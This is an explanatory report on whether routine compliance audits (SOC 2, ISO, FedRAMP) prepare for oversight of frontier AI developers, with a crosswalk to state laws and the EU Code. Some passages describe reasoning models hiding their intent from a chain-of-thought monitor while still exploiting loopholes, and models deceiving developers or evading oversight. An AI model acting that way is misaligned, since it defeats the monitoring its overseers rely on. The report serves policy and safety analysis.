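# Whether routine compliance audits build capacity for frontier AI oversight

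## What SOC 2, ISO and FedRAMP audits examine, and what frontier oversight needs

In a routine compliance audit, an outside auditor periodically checks an organisation's procedures and technical safeguards against a published standard. Software companies pay for them because corporate and government customers want proof of sound security before they hand over data. Three regimes matter most to companies that sell AI. SOC 2 is a reporting scheme that the American accounting profession runs. ISO and IEC, two standards bodies in Geneva, publish standards for how an organisation manages information security and, since 2023, AI. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, vets the cloud services that US agencies use.

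Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, already hold many of these credentials. Officials, researchers and some of the developers have started to ask for frontier oversight as well, meaning outside checks on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with building weapons. Some people expect the older audits to provide a foundation for these checks, while others expect them to provide mostly reassurance. Which expectation is sounder depends a good deal on what the auditors examine.

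SOC 2, ISO and FedRAMP audits mostly examine controls, which are procedures or technical measures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. Examples include requiring a second engineer to approve every change to live code and setting an alarm to sound when someone copies an unusually large file.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a service organisation, meaning a company that runs systems or handles data for others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover the five categories named in the title of its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The criteria state outcomes, such as that only authorised people can get into a system, and the company designs its own controls to reach them. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria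 (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that AICPA's 2022 revision changed the "points of focus", the explanatory prompts beneath each criterion, but not the criteria themselves.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company first chooses its categories (security is required), describes its system and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. A certified public accounting (CPA) firm then examines these and gives its opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the finished report contains the description, management's assertion, the opinion and, if the auditor tested how the controls operated, the tests and their results. The signed opinion is what makes it a SOC 2 report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a "SOC 2" that the firm read through with a client and found the vendor had written without an auditor.

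SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers a company's controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report covers them over a period (KirkpatrickPrice, *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*). Suppose a company's control is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor samples the staff who left during the period and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. If one account stayed open for a month, the auditor records an exception.

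An exception doesn't by itself prevent an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. The auditor judges whether the exceptions, taken with any other controls that serve the same purpose, mean that the company missed a criterion. If not, the opinion is unqualified and the exceptions stay in the results at the back of the report. If so, the auditor qualifies the opinion and names the deficiency. In worse cases, the auditor gives an adverse opinion or declines to give any opinion.

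State boards of accountancy license the CPA firms, and other accountants periodically review their work, but whether this maintains quality is disputed. Companies usually renew the report every year, though the period it covers can vary. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its 2025 report covered the six months from January to June, and its next one covers the twelve months to 30 June 2026. Customers have to log in to read these reports, and often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

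### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

The two ISO standards concern management systems, meaning the cycle of policies, named roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. ISO/IEC 27001 applies this cycle to information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies it to AI. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor how its systems perform and act when something goes wrong.

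Each standard also has an annex of controls, but sources differ on how binding it is. Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025) says that certification includes compliance with 38 controls under nine objectives, while Google Cloud's compliance page *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The statement of applicability explains most of this difference. In this document, a company seeking certification lists the annex controls that apply to it and justifies any it leaves out, and the auditor then checks the company against that list. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued for Google's Firebase products refers to a statement of applicability dated 19 July 2024. Without that statement, a reader of the certificate can't tell which controls it covers.

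Sigman works for Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the standard but also knows the procedure well. He describes two stages. The first takes a day or two, and the auditor reads policies and documents to see whether the company is ready. The second takes one to three weeks, during which auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the management system and its controls operate. Once the company has dealt with any nonconformities, it gets a certificate that lasts three years. Shorter surveillance audits follow every twelve months and cover how the system is run and a sample of the annex controls. A full recertification audit then starts the cycle again.

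Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, conduct ISO audits, and an accreditation body checks that they are competent and impartial. According to Sigman, the check includes sitting in on an audit and is repeated every year. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, accredits Schellman. CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026.

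An ISO certification audit produces a certificate of a few pages, with less detail than a SOC 2 report. It names the standard, the dates and the products but does not describe any tests. On an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for Google's advertising business, EY CertifyPoint (2025) states that the document "is not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation against the standard, because the assessment relies on samples. EY CertifyPoint (2026) uses the same words on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard.

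### FedRAMP

FedRAMP draws its security and privacy controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Low, Moderate and High baselines require more controls for services whose failure would do more harm. On the older route, Rev5 (named after the catalogue's fifth revision), the provider documents how it meets each control in its baseline. A third-party assessment organisation recognised by FedRAMP then tests the controls and reports the results, FedRAMP reviews the package, and each agency decides for itself whether to use the service. FedRAMP recognised one new assessor in June 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). Monitoring continues after approval, and for years this mainly meant monthly vulnerability scans, along with lists of unfixed weaknesses and dates for fixing them.

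Much of this is changing. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, announced a new route called 20x. Providers on this route show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, relying as far as possible on data that their own systems generate and software checks automatically. FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they cover both routes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must file quarterly reports, give notice of significant changes and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes. FedRAMP (2026) also requires applicants to supply a package that they have verified within the previous seven days.

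The rules took effect on 4 July 2026 for new 20x applicants. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), they apply to everyone from 1 January 2027, and the programme will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 approvals stay active until at least the end of 2028. The transition is still at an early stage. FedRAMP's changelog records the first full 20x certification at Class C (formerly Moderate) on 2 November 2026. Class D (formerly High) has only draft requirements for a pilot, which FedScoop reported was planned for the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027.

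FedRAMP also now uses the term "certification" for what the law calls a FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that "far too many people", inside and outside government, believed an authorization meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk. It never meant that, and an agency that wants to use the service must still weigh the risk and sign its own approval.

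### What the frontier developers hold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state most of their credentials on their own pages. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products that each audit covers, and the FedRAMP marketplace shows the company's government approval. Anthropic lists its certificates in one help article and covers government use in another. Google's entries come from Google Cloud documentation, a Google privacy paper and, for the date of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Manfra's *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (2024). There is less public information about Elon Musk's company xAI. The sources are xAI's *Security*, a page of answers to customers, and FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

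| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | FedRAMP | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2, July 2025 to June 2026 | Yes | Not on its own pages | 20x Pilot, Class C (Moderate) | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes, since January 2025 | High, for Claude for Government | July 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, since December 2024 | High, for Gemini in Workspace | August 2026; FedRAMP entry undated |
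| xAI | Type 2, by its own statement | Details only under confidentiality agreement | Details only under confidentiality agreement | Seeking High, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor | April 2026; SOC 2 entry undated |

One cell in the table is uncertain because CEPA lists OpenAI as holding ISO/IEC 42001, but OpenAI's status page and trust portal list other ISO standards and not that one. Google refers its customers to IAF CertSearch, an international register of accredited certificates, and a buyer could also use it to check whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

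A tick in such a table means little without its scope, which is the set of systems, sites, period and criteria that the audit covers. The company largely chooses the scope itself. The Trust Services Criteria allow an examination of a whole entity, a division, a single function or one type of information. Anthropic's listed certificates belong to its commercial products, and a separate page covers the consumer versions of Claude. Claude for Government has FedRAMP approval at the High level, while Claude Enterprise has none. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate government versions with fewer features, in which ChatGPT offers only its chat mode and programmers must send requests to a designated government address. Scope can also include a model. According to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*,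 IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. FedRAMP's scope excludes the model. Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that compliance therefore depends on the platform that hosts them.

### What frontier oversight asks

Anyone overseeing a frontier developer first wants to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as walking a novice through making a pathogen, breaking into a well-defended network, or evading the people running it. A tester needs access to the model itself, preferably with its refusals switched off, and enough skill and time to draw out what it can do. If the model does poorly, the tester may simply not have tried hard or skillfully enough. None of the three audit regimes includes such a test. When FedRAMP decided in August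 2025 to fast-track AI services, its published criteria covered single sign-on, role-based access, separation of customer data and demand from federal agencies, but not what the model might help a user do (FedRAMP 2025).

Frontier oversight also needs to establish whether safeguards work, including filters, monitoring, refusals and the security around the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). An auditor can confirm that a monitor ran all year, but it is harder to tell whether the monitor catches what it should. Research that OpenAI posts on its own trust portal shows how misleading a monitor's alarms can be. OpenAI found that a second model could read the chains of thought of reasoning models and spot when they were exploiting loopholes. When OpenAI penalised the models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued but the models hid their intent, so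 the drop in alarms would have looked like progress on a checklist.

Finally, an overseer asks whether the company follows its frontier safety framework, the published policy in which a developer says how it will test for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example, and some legislatures have begun to attach legal duties to such frameworks. Here the work begins to resemble ordinary auditing. The overseer checks whether the tests were run before release and on the released version, who read the results, and whether anyone overruled them. But a company can follow a poor framework exactly and still pass a procedural audit.

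### The capacity argument and the false-assurance argument

The argument that routine audits build capacity for frontier oversight is strongest for model theft. A developer's safeguards no longer apply once its model is stolen, so keeping the weights secure is part of limiting severe risk. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors routinely examine the relevant controls, including access rights, logging and change approval. The argument is also strong for records. A company that has completed a twelve-month Type 2 examination has had to produce dated evidence, with a named owner, for a year of routine decisions. Someone checking whether the company tested its model for weapons risks before launch needs the same kind of evidence. The company also has contracts that allow outside access and staff who are used to outsiders reading their tickets. A developer without any of this would have to build it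 in the middle of a release schedule.

Some direct evidence supports this. Sigman reports that organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse their controls for risk assessment, internal audit, incident response and performance monitoring when they seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification. FedRAMP's new entry tier, Class A, likewise starts from an existing outside assessment such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report. In both cases, however, one set of security or management paperwork supports another, and neither involves testing a model.

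The argument that routine audits build capacity for frontier AI oversight would be stronger if frontier reviewers found real faults using a developer's existing audit records, or if failures fell in other industries after regulators built strict rules on routine audits. A measurable difference in conduct between certified firms and similar uncertified ones would also help. The argument would be weaker if a requirement-by-requirement comparison showed that routine audits and frontier oversight share little beyond security and record-keeping, or if audit firms had nobody who could judge a capability test.

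The false-assurance argument is that people may take a passed audit as evidence of safety that the audit never examined. A developer could hold a clean SOC 2 opinion, a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a current FedRAMP authorization while its model gave competent help with a pathogen. The auditors would have made no mistake, because nobody had asked them to check for that. The company wrote the controls, chose much of the scope and paid the examiner. People then hear about the credential without its caveats. Anthropic (2025) announced that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety" and hoped it would give the public further assurance of that commitment. CEPA lists things the certificate does not guarantee, including that nobody can misuse Claude, but still calls it "AI's first global trust mark". On this view, the harm extends beyond a few misled buyers. Officials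 who believe someone has already checked will feel less need to pay for a real check, and developers will learn that they get credit for producing evidence.

FedRAMP's own account of its past is the most telling evidence, because the programme had no reason to exaggerate its failings. It writes that the dated plans for fixing weaknesses served mostly to accept them for long periods, and that "continuous monitoring" had come to mean vulnerability scans. This is checklist compliance, meeting the letter of a requirement without the practice behind it, and it took hold in a programme with government reviewers and recognised assessors. FedRAMP did notice the problem and rewrite its rules, which defenders of the audits can cite as a sign of capacity. But it did so about fifteen years after the programme began, and severe AI risks may not allow that much time.

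Evidence for the false-assurance argument would include certified firms failing on matters their auditors covered, and buyers or lawmakers accepting a certificate where they would otherwise have demanded a test of the model. The argument would weaken if most readers of these documents understood what they do and do not cover, or if certified developers gave outside testers the earliest and most extensive access. Evidence for one argument does not automatically count against the other. A developer's access logs might save a frontier reviewer months of work while its list of certificates persuaded a procurement officer that no such reviewer was necessary.

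## Matching existing controls to frontier-risk duties

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one regime to those of another. Compliance teams use crosswalks to avoid duplicate work. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for instance, can look up which of its controls also meet the SOC 2 criteria and collect the evidence once. A crosswalk can also show how much of a frontier developer's routine audit work would count towards frontier oversight.

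A crosswalk can easily overstate how well two sets of requirements match, because almost any two requirements look alike if the wording is general enough. SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the frontier AI laws all require some kind of risk assessment, but a company can assess supplier failures and power cuts thoroughly without ever considering whether its model could help someone culture a pathogen. A useful crosswalk therefore starts from the exact text of the duties.

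### The duties and their present status

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

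A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it uses recognised standards, sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, reviews risk before release or extensive internal use, uses outside assessors, updates the framework, secures unreleased model weights, handles incidents, governs all of this internally, and manages the risks of its own use of its models. Each new model also needs a transparency report. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

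SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of these topics. For example, a developer must describe how it secures its weights and then follow that description, which is easier if the description is modest. A crosswalk therefore needs to cover the developer's published framework as well as the statute, because the framework contains most of the commitments an auditor could test.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill text from the New York State Assembly (2026) lists the same ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each. It also gives them 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. A new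 office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements by rule. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the third state law to follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", and the first to require independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have a disclosure statement on file. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year start on 1 January 2028.

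The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the audit terms. The terms described here come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed version, but Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed Act agrees with it on the main ones. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated, and how its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

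An accountant would recognise most of this. The bill does not require the auditor to test a model, and the audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor would check whether the company has an incident process but would have no explicit duty to check whether the company reported incidents within the 72-hour deadline. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal separately with who may audit AI.

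No federal statute displaces these laws. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists several congressional bills that would require audits or evaluations before release, none of which has passed. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, could change the Illinois audit. Two House members introduced it in July 2026, and it would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text is not yet out.

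The European Commission released the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to start a year later.

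The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Its substantive requirements are stricter than those of the state laws. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the requirement that risk tiers be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not reached. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before they put it on the market. They report a serious and irreversible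 disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

### One row in full: from customer data to model weights

Each row quotes a duty, the developer's own commitment under it, and the closest control that an auditor already examines. It then compares them on what the control protects, against whom, and how the auditor tests it. Quoting both sides lets readers check the match, which they couldn't do from a tick alone. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the third draft of the EU Code, with excerpts from companies' public documents for each measure.

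Each control gets one of three verdicts. It *carries over* if an auditor could test the duty with existing procedures once the company adds that duty to the scope. It *carries over if extended* if the same kind of control works but needs new objects, triggers or tests. It is *absent* if the routine regimes have only a loosely related control.

All three state laws refer to securing unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The EU Code also covers theft, physical security and insider risk, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. METR found weight security in 11 of 12 published frontier safety policies, so developers have mostly already accepted the duty to protect weights.

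The closest existing control is the one that protects customer data. To meet the SOC 2 access criteria (CC6), a company might write a control that lets only staff in approved roles open the production database, requires a manager to approve each request, and has the security team review the access list every quarter. The access control family in NIST SP 800-53 has close equivalents. An auditor might test the control by picking 25 accounts, looking for the manager's approval of each, and checking that all four quarterly reviews took place.

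A control written for the production database is harder to apply to unreleased model weights, first because developers' audits cover named products and an unreleased model isn't in a product yet. Its weights sit on training clusters, in storage for copies saved during training, on evaluation machines, and sometimes with an outside cloud supplier. The company has to list all of these places and add them to the audit's scope before an auditor can test anything.

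A list of approved people also protects model weights less well than it protects customer records. Few engineers need to read customer records, so that list can be short. Researchers and many automated jobs running under machine accounts use weights every day. A list that includes a whole research department can be accurate, approved and reviewed on time and still protect very little. The company needs a control that allows people to use a model but not copy it, such as an interface that lets researchers run experiments without giving them the file.

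Controls on model weights also need to work quickly. An intruder in a customer database may take some of the records, but someone who copies a set of weights has the whole model, and the developer can't get it back. A 10-gigabit connection can move a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes, so a quarterly review could find the theft months late. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the copy takes about 22 hours, which gives someone time to answer an alarm.

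The usual treatment of exceptions doesn't suit model weights either. A SOC 2 auditor can record one stray account and still give a clean opinion, but that account may be enough for someone to copy all the weights. The report should therefore state how long each stray account stayed open and whether anyone used it.

The adversary is different too. METR notes that developers commit to protecting weights from "increasingly sophisticated adversaries", and an auditor can't tell from a sample of approval tickets whether a skilled intruder would get through. FedRAMP's Rev5 route includes penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system. A developer could ask such testers to try to get a file of that size off the training cluster.

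Finally, the state laws cover modification as well as theft. Someone with access could retrain the weights slightly to plant a hidden behaviour, and the logs might record only an authorised job saving a file. SOC 2's change-management criterion (CC8.1) already requires companies to approve and record each change to their software. A company could extend this to weights by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of every saved version and investigating any file that doesn't match.

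The verdict for this row is "carries over if extended". The developer keeps its login system, approval tickets, process for departing staff and logs, but has to add the inventory, the limits on copying, the fingerprints and the hostile test. A company that relied only on its existing SOC 2 report would be missing all four additions.

### SOC 2 has no criteria of its own for AI

The AICPA does not appear to have issued AI-specific criteria for SOC 2, and its 2022 revision did not change the existing criteria. An AI developer's SOC 2 report is therefore based on the same criteria as a payroll company's.

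Of the five SOC 2 categories, processing integrity sounds the most relevant to a model's behaviour. It concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, judged against the company's own objectives. A chatbot that promptly answers a dangerous question could meet all of these criteria unless the company's objectives included refusing such questions.

An accountant can add outside criteria to a SOC 2 examination, and firms sell the result as "SOC 2+". A developer could use this kind of examination to have its accountant report on AI controls that another body wrote. The label "AI SOC 2" has no fixed meaning, so a buyer offered one should check the auditor's opinion to see which criteria were applied.

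### What standards and safety frameworks each do better

ISO and IEC have done more on AI than the AICPA, so their standards are a better place to look for matches. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares international risk-management standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It also uses ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

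The memo does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because risk management is only one component of the standard. It is therefore evidence about the risk-management tradition that ISO/IEC 42001 draws on, not about the certificates that developers hold.

Standards define risk levels more clearly than developers' frameworks do. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The frameworks mostly leave the definition implicit and set thresholds by what a model can do, often without linking them to the likelihood or severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether tiers are comparable across risks, so a "high" rating for cyberattacks may not mean the same as a "high" rating for biology. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

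Standards also cover process more thoroughly than the published frameworks. They include a search for unknown risks, while most of the frameworks start from a fixed list of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The standards place ultimate responsibility with top management, separate the bodies that oversee risk from the people who manage it, and emphasize that the work needs enough staff and money. Under ISO 31000, a company must also assess whether its existing controls work, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and record the reasons for its decision. The frameworks cover some of these points, but inconsistently.

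The developers' frameworks give better guidance on handling a frontier model than the general standards do. Anthropic and Microsoft start with quicker tests that trigger deeper ones if a model shows warning signs. Google tests models with extra tools attached, so the results reflect what people will be able to build with them. Meta ties its risk thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Several frameworks include outside stress-testing, channels for reporting incidents, filters against misuse and staged release, which the general standards rarely cover. Developers can also revise their frameworks at any time, while ISO reviews its standards every five years.

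The memo compares documents, so it can't show that either approach prevents harm, and it acknowledges that developers may do more internally than they publish. It does suggest how the two approaches could work together. An auditor trained on ISO standards could ask a developer why it put its biology threshold where it did, who approved it, and what test result would count as crossing it. Many developers couldn't answer these questions from their published frameworks. The auditor could ask them without knowing biology, but would need that knowledge to judge the answers.

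### The crosswalk

The table applies the same method to eleven duties. All of them appear in the three state laws except the annual audit, which is only in the Illinois law. The EU Code has counterparts to most of them. The verdicts are judgements about the criteria, and a particular company's controls could be better or worse.

| Duty | Nearest existing control | What it lacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
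| Govern the framework internally so that staff carry it out | SOC 2 control environment and monitoring (CC1, CC4); ISO/IEC 42001 roles and internal audit | Little, once the framework is in scope | Carries over |
| Keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years | ISO/IEC 42001 documented information; NIST SP 800-53 rules on retaining records | At most, a longer retention period | Carries over |
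| Review risk before release or extensive internal use | SOC 2 change management (CC8.1); NIST configuration management (CM) | Results of severe-risk tests, and a reviewer who can stop the launch | Carries over if extended |
| Secure unreleased model weights | SOC 2 access criteria (CC6); NIST access control (AC) | An inventory of copies, limits on copying, hostile tests | Carries over if extended |
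| Handle and report critical safety incidents | SOC 2 incident response (CC7); NIST incident response (IR) | Alarms for dangerous model behaviour; the legal deadlines | Carries over if extended |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | SOC 2 system description; ISO/IEC 42001 information for users | Summaries of severe-risk assessments | Carries over if extended |
| Undergo an annual independent audit of compliance | SOC 2 Type 2 examination; ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit | Expertise in frontier-model safety; settled criteria | Carries over if extended |
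| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | ISO/IEC 42001 risk criteria | Any measure of what a model can do | Absent |
| Assess whether a model has those capabilities | ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment and system validation | Skilled attempts to draw out dangerous abilities | Absent |
| Assess whether mitigations work | ISO/IEC 42001 risk treatment; NIST penetration testing (CA-8) | Attempts to get past refusals, filters and monitors | Absent |
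| Manage risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | NIST insider-threat programme (PM-12); ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment | Any treatment of the model itself as a possible insider | Absent |

The incident row matches well on procedure. A company with a working SOC 2 incident process already has people on call, a way to rank events, and a record of what they did. FedRAMP's shortest reporting deadline is 15 minutes, so a company that meets it should manage a 72-hour one. Recognising the event is harder. One type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A security team that watches for stolen passwords and malware may have no alarm for this.

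Ordinary security practice is stricter than the state laws about stolen weights. All three laws count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A SOC 2 incident process would treat the theft as a serious event from the start, although the company might have no duty under the frontier laws to tell the state. An official could therefore learn of thefts that the statutory reports omit by also asking for the routine records.

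The mitigation row is marked "absent," but it is the closest call. Penetration testers already think like attackers, and a company could hire some of them to try to get past a model's refusals. However, the skill and the measure of success are different. A penetration tester can show that a login system has a hole, while someone assessing a biology safeguard has to judge whether the answers that get through would help a person make a weapon.

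### How much carries over

Existing controls cover two of the eleven duties as they stand, would cover five more if extended, and do not address the other four. These seven full or partial matches support the argument that routine audits build capacity. However, the share depends on how the duties are divided. Splitting weight security into theft, modification and insider risk, for example, would raise it without improving safety.

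Release reviews and transparency reports, two of the duties that existing controls could cover if extended, depend on duties that those controls don't cover at all. In a release review, someone reads test results and decides whether to launch. SOC 2's change-management procedure can show that the review took place and who approved the launch, but the reviewers have nothing useful to read if nobody properly tested for weapons capability. Transparency reports have the same problem because they largely summarise those assessments.

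The four absent duties all require someone to make a judgement about the model itself: what it can do, which abilities are too dangerous, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it might act against its developer. METR's comparison of the developers' own policies shows a similar but less clear gap. All twelve policies include accountability measures and a process for updates, while nine set capability thresholds and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. But all twelve include safeguards on deployment, so developers make commitments about the model itself. Existing controls give auditors little help in checking whether those commitments work.

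## Judging whether the auditors can do frontier work

The usual term for someone able to evaluate a model, "qualified auditor", covers three things that are better judged separately. Skill is whether the reviewers can tell a good test of a dangerous capability from a poor one. Independence is whether they would report a result the developer doesn't want to hear. Capacity is whether they have the people, time and access to reach a result at all.

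A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. A large accounting firm has plenty of staff, but few of them have ever tried to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, employs people who do this for a living, but it sent only six of them into Anthropic in October 2026.

### What each kind of reviewer knows

Accountants and certifiers know how to plan an examination, choose a sample, trace a record to its source and write an opinion that outsiders can rely on. Technical evaluators know how models behave under test. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that completes more than half of a set of virology tasks, and a model scores 10 percent in its pre-release test. An accountant can confirm that the developer tested the right version of the model and that the responsible executive saw the score.

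An evaluator would ask how many tries the model had at each task. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each independent try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65 percent of the time, so the same model could land on either side of the threshold depending on how many tries the tester allowed. The evaluator would also ask whether the model was still refusing dangerous requests during the test, and whether it had the tools that a determined user would give it.

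In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own framework, and rated each on five criteria. They call this check a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risk low enough even if the company followed it perfectly.

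| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms (METR, Apollo Research) | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms (Accenture, McKinsey) | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
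| AI audit firms (BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms (NCC Group, Mandiant) | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No row in the table is rated high in every column. The Big Four and the evaluation firms come closest to filling each other's gaps, so Homewood and colleagues favour combinations. A developer could hire two firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts to another. Accounting firms already bring in outside specialists this way. But each partner can blame the other if the review misses something.

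The ratings are judgements by people in the field, one of whom works at METR, and nobody has yet tested them by having two kinds of firm review the same developer. They also describe whole categories of firm. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, and the other firms that do most routine audits of AI companies fall somewhere between the AI audit and security audit rows.

The review method matters as much as the choice of reviewer. The reviewer can work directly from the framework's text, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into processes and rate their maturity. Working from the text is cheapest, but the text is often too vague to check. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Under a clause in Anthropic's policy, the company "may" seek outside experts' input before its final decisions, so no auditor could find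 it in breach of that clause. Homewood and colleagues suggest rewriting such clauses as if-then commitments, or asking the reviewer to list every clause that needs more definition.

Accountants are good at turning a framework into controls, but someone has to decide what each control should require. A team without model expertise will tend to write controls it knows how to check, such as "the company completed the biology evaluation before launch".

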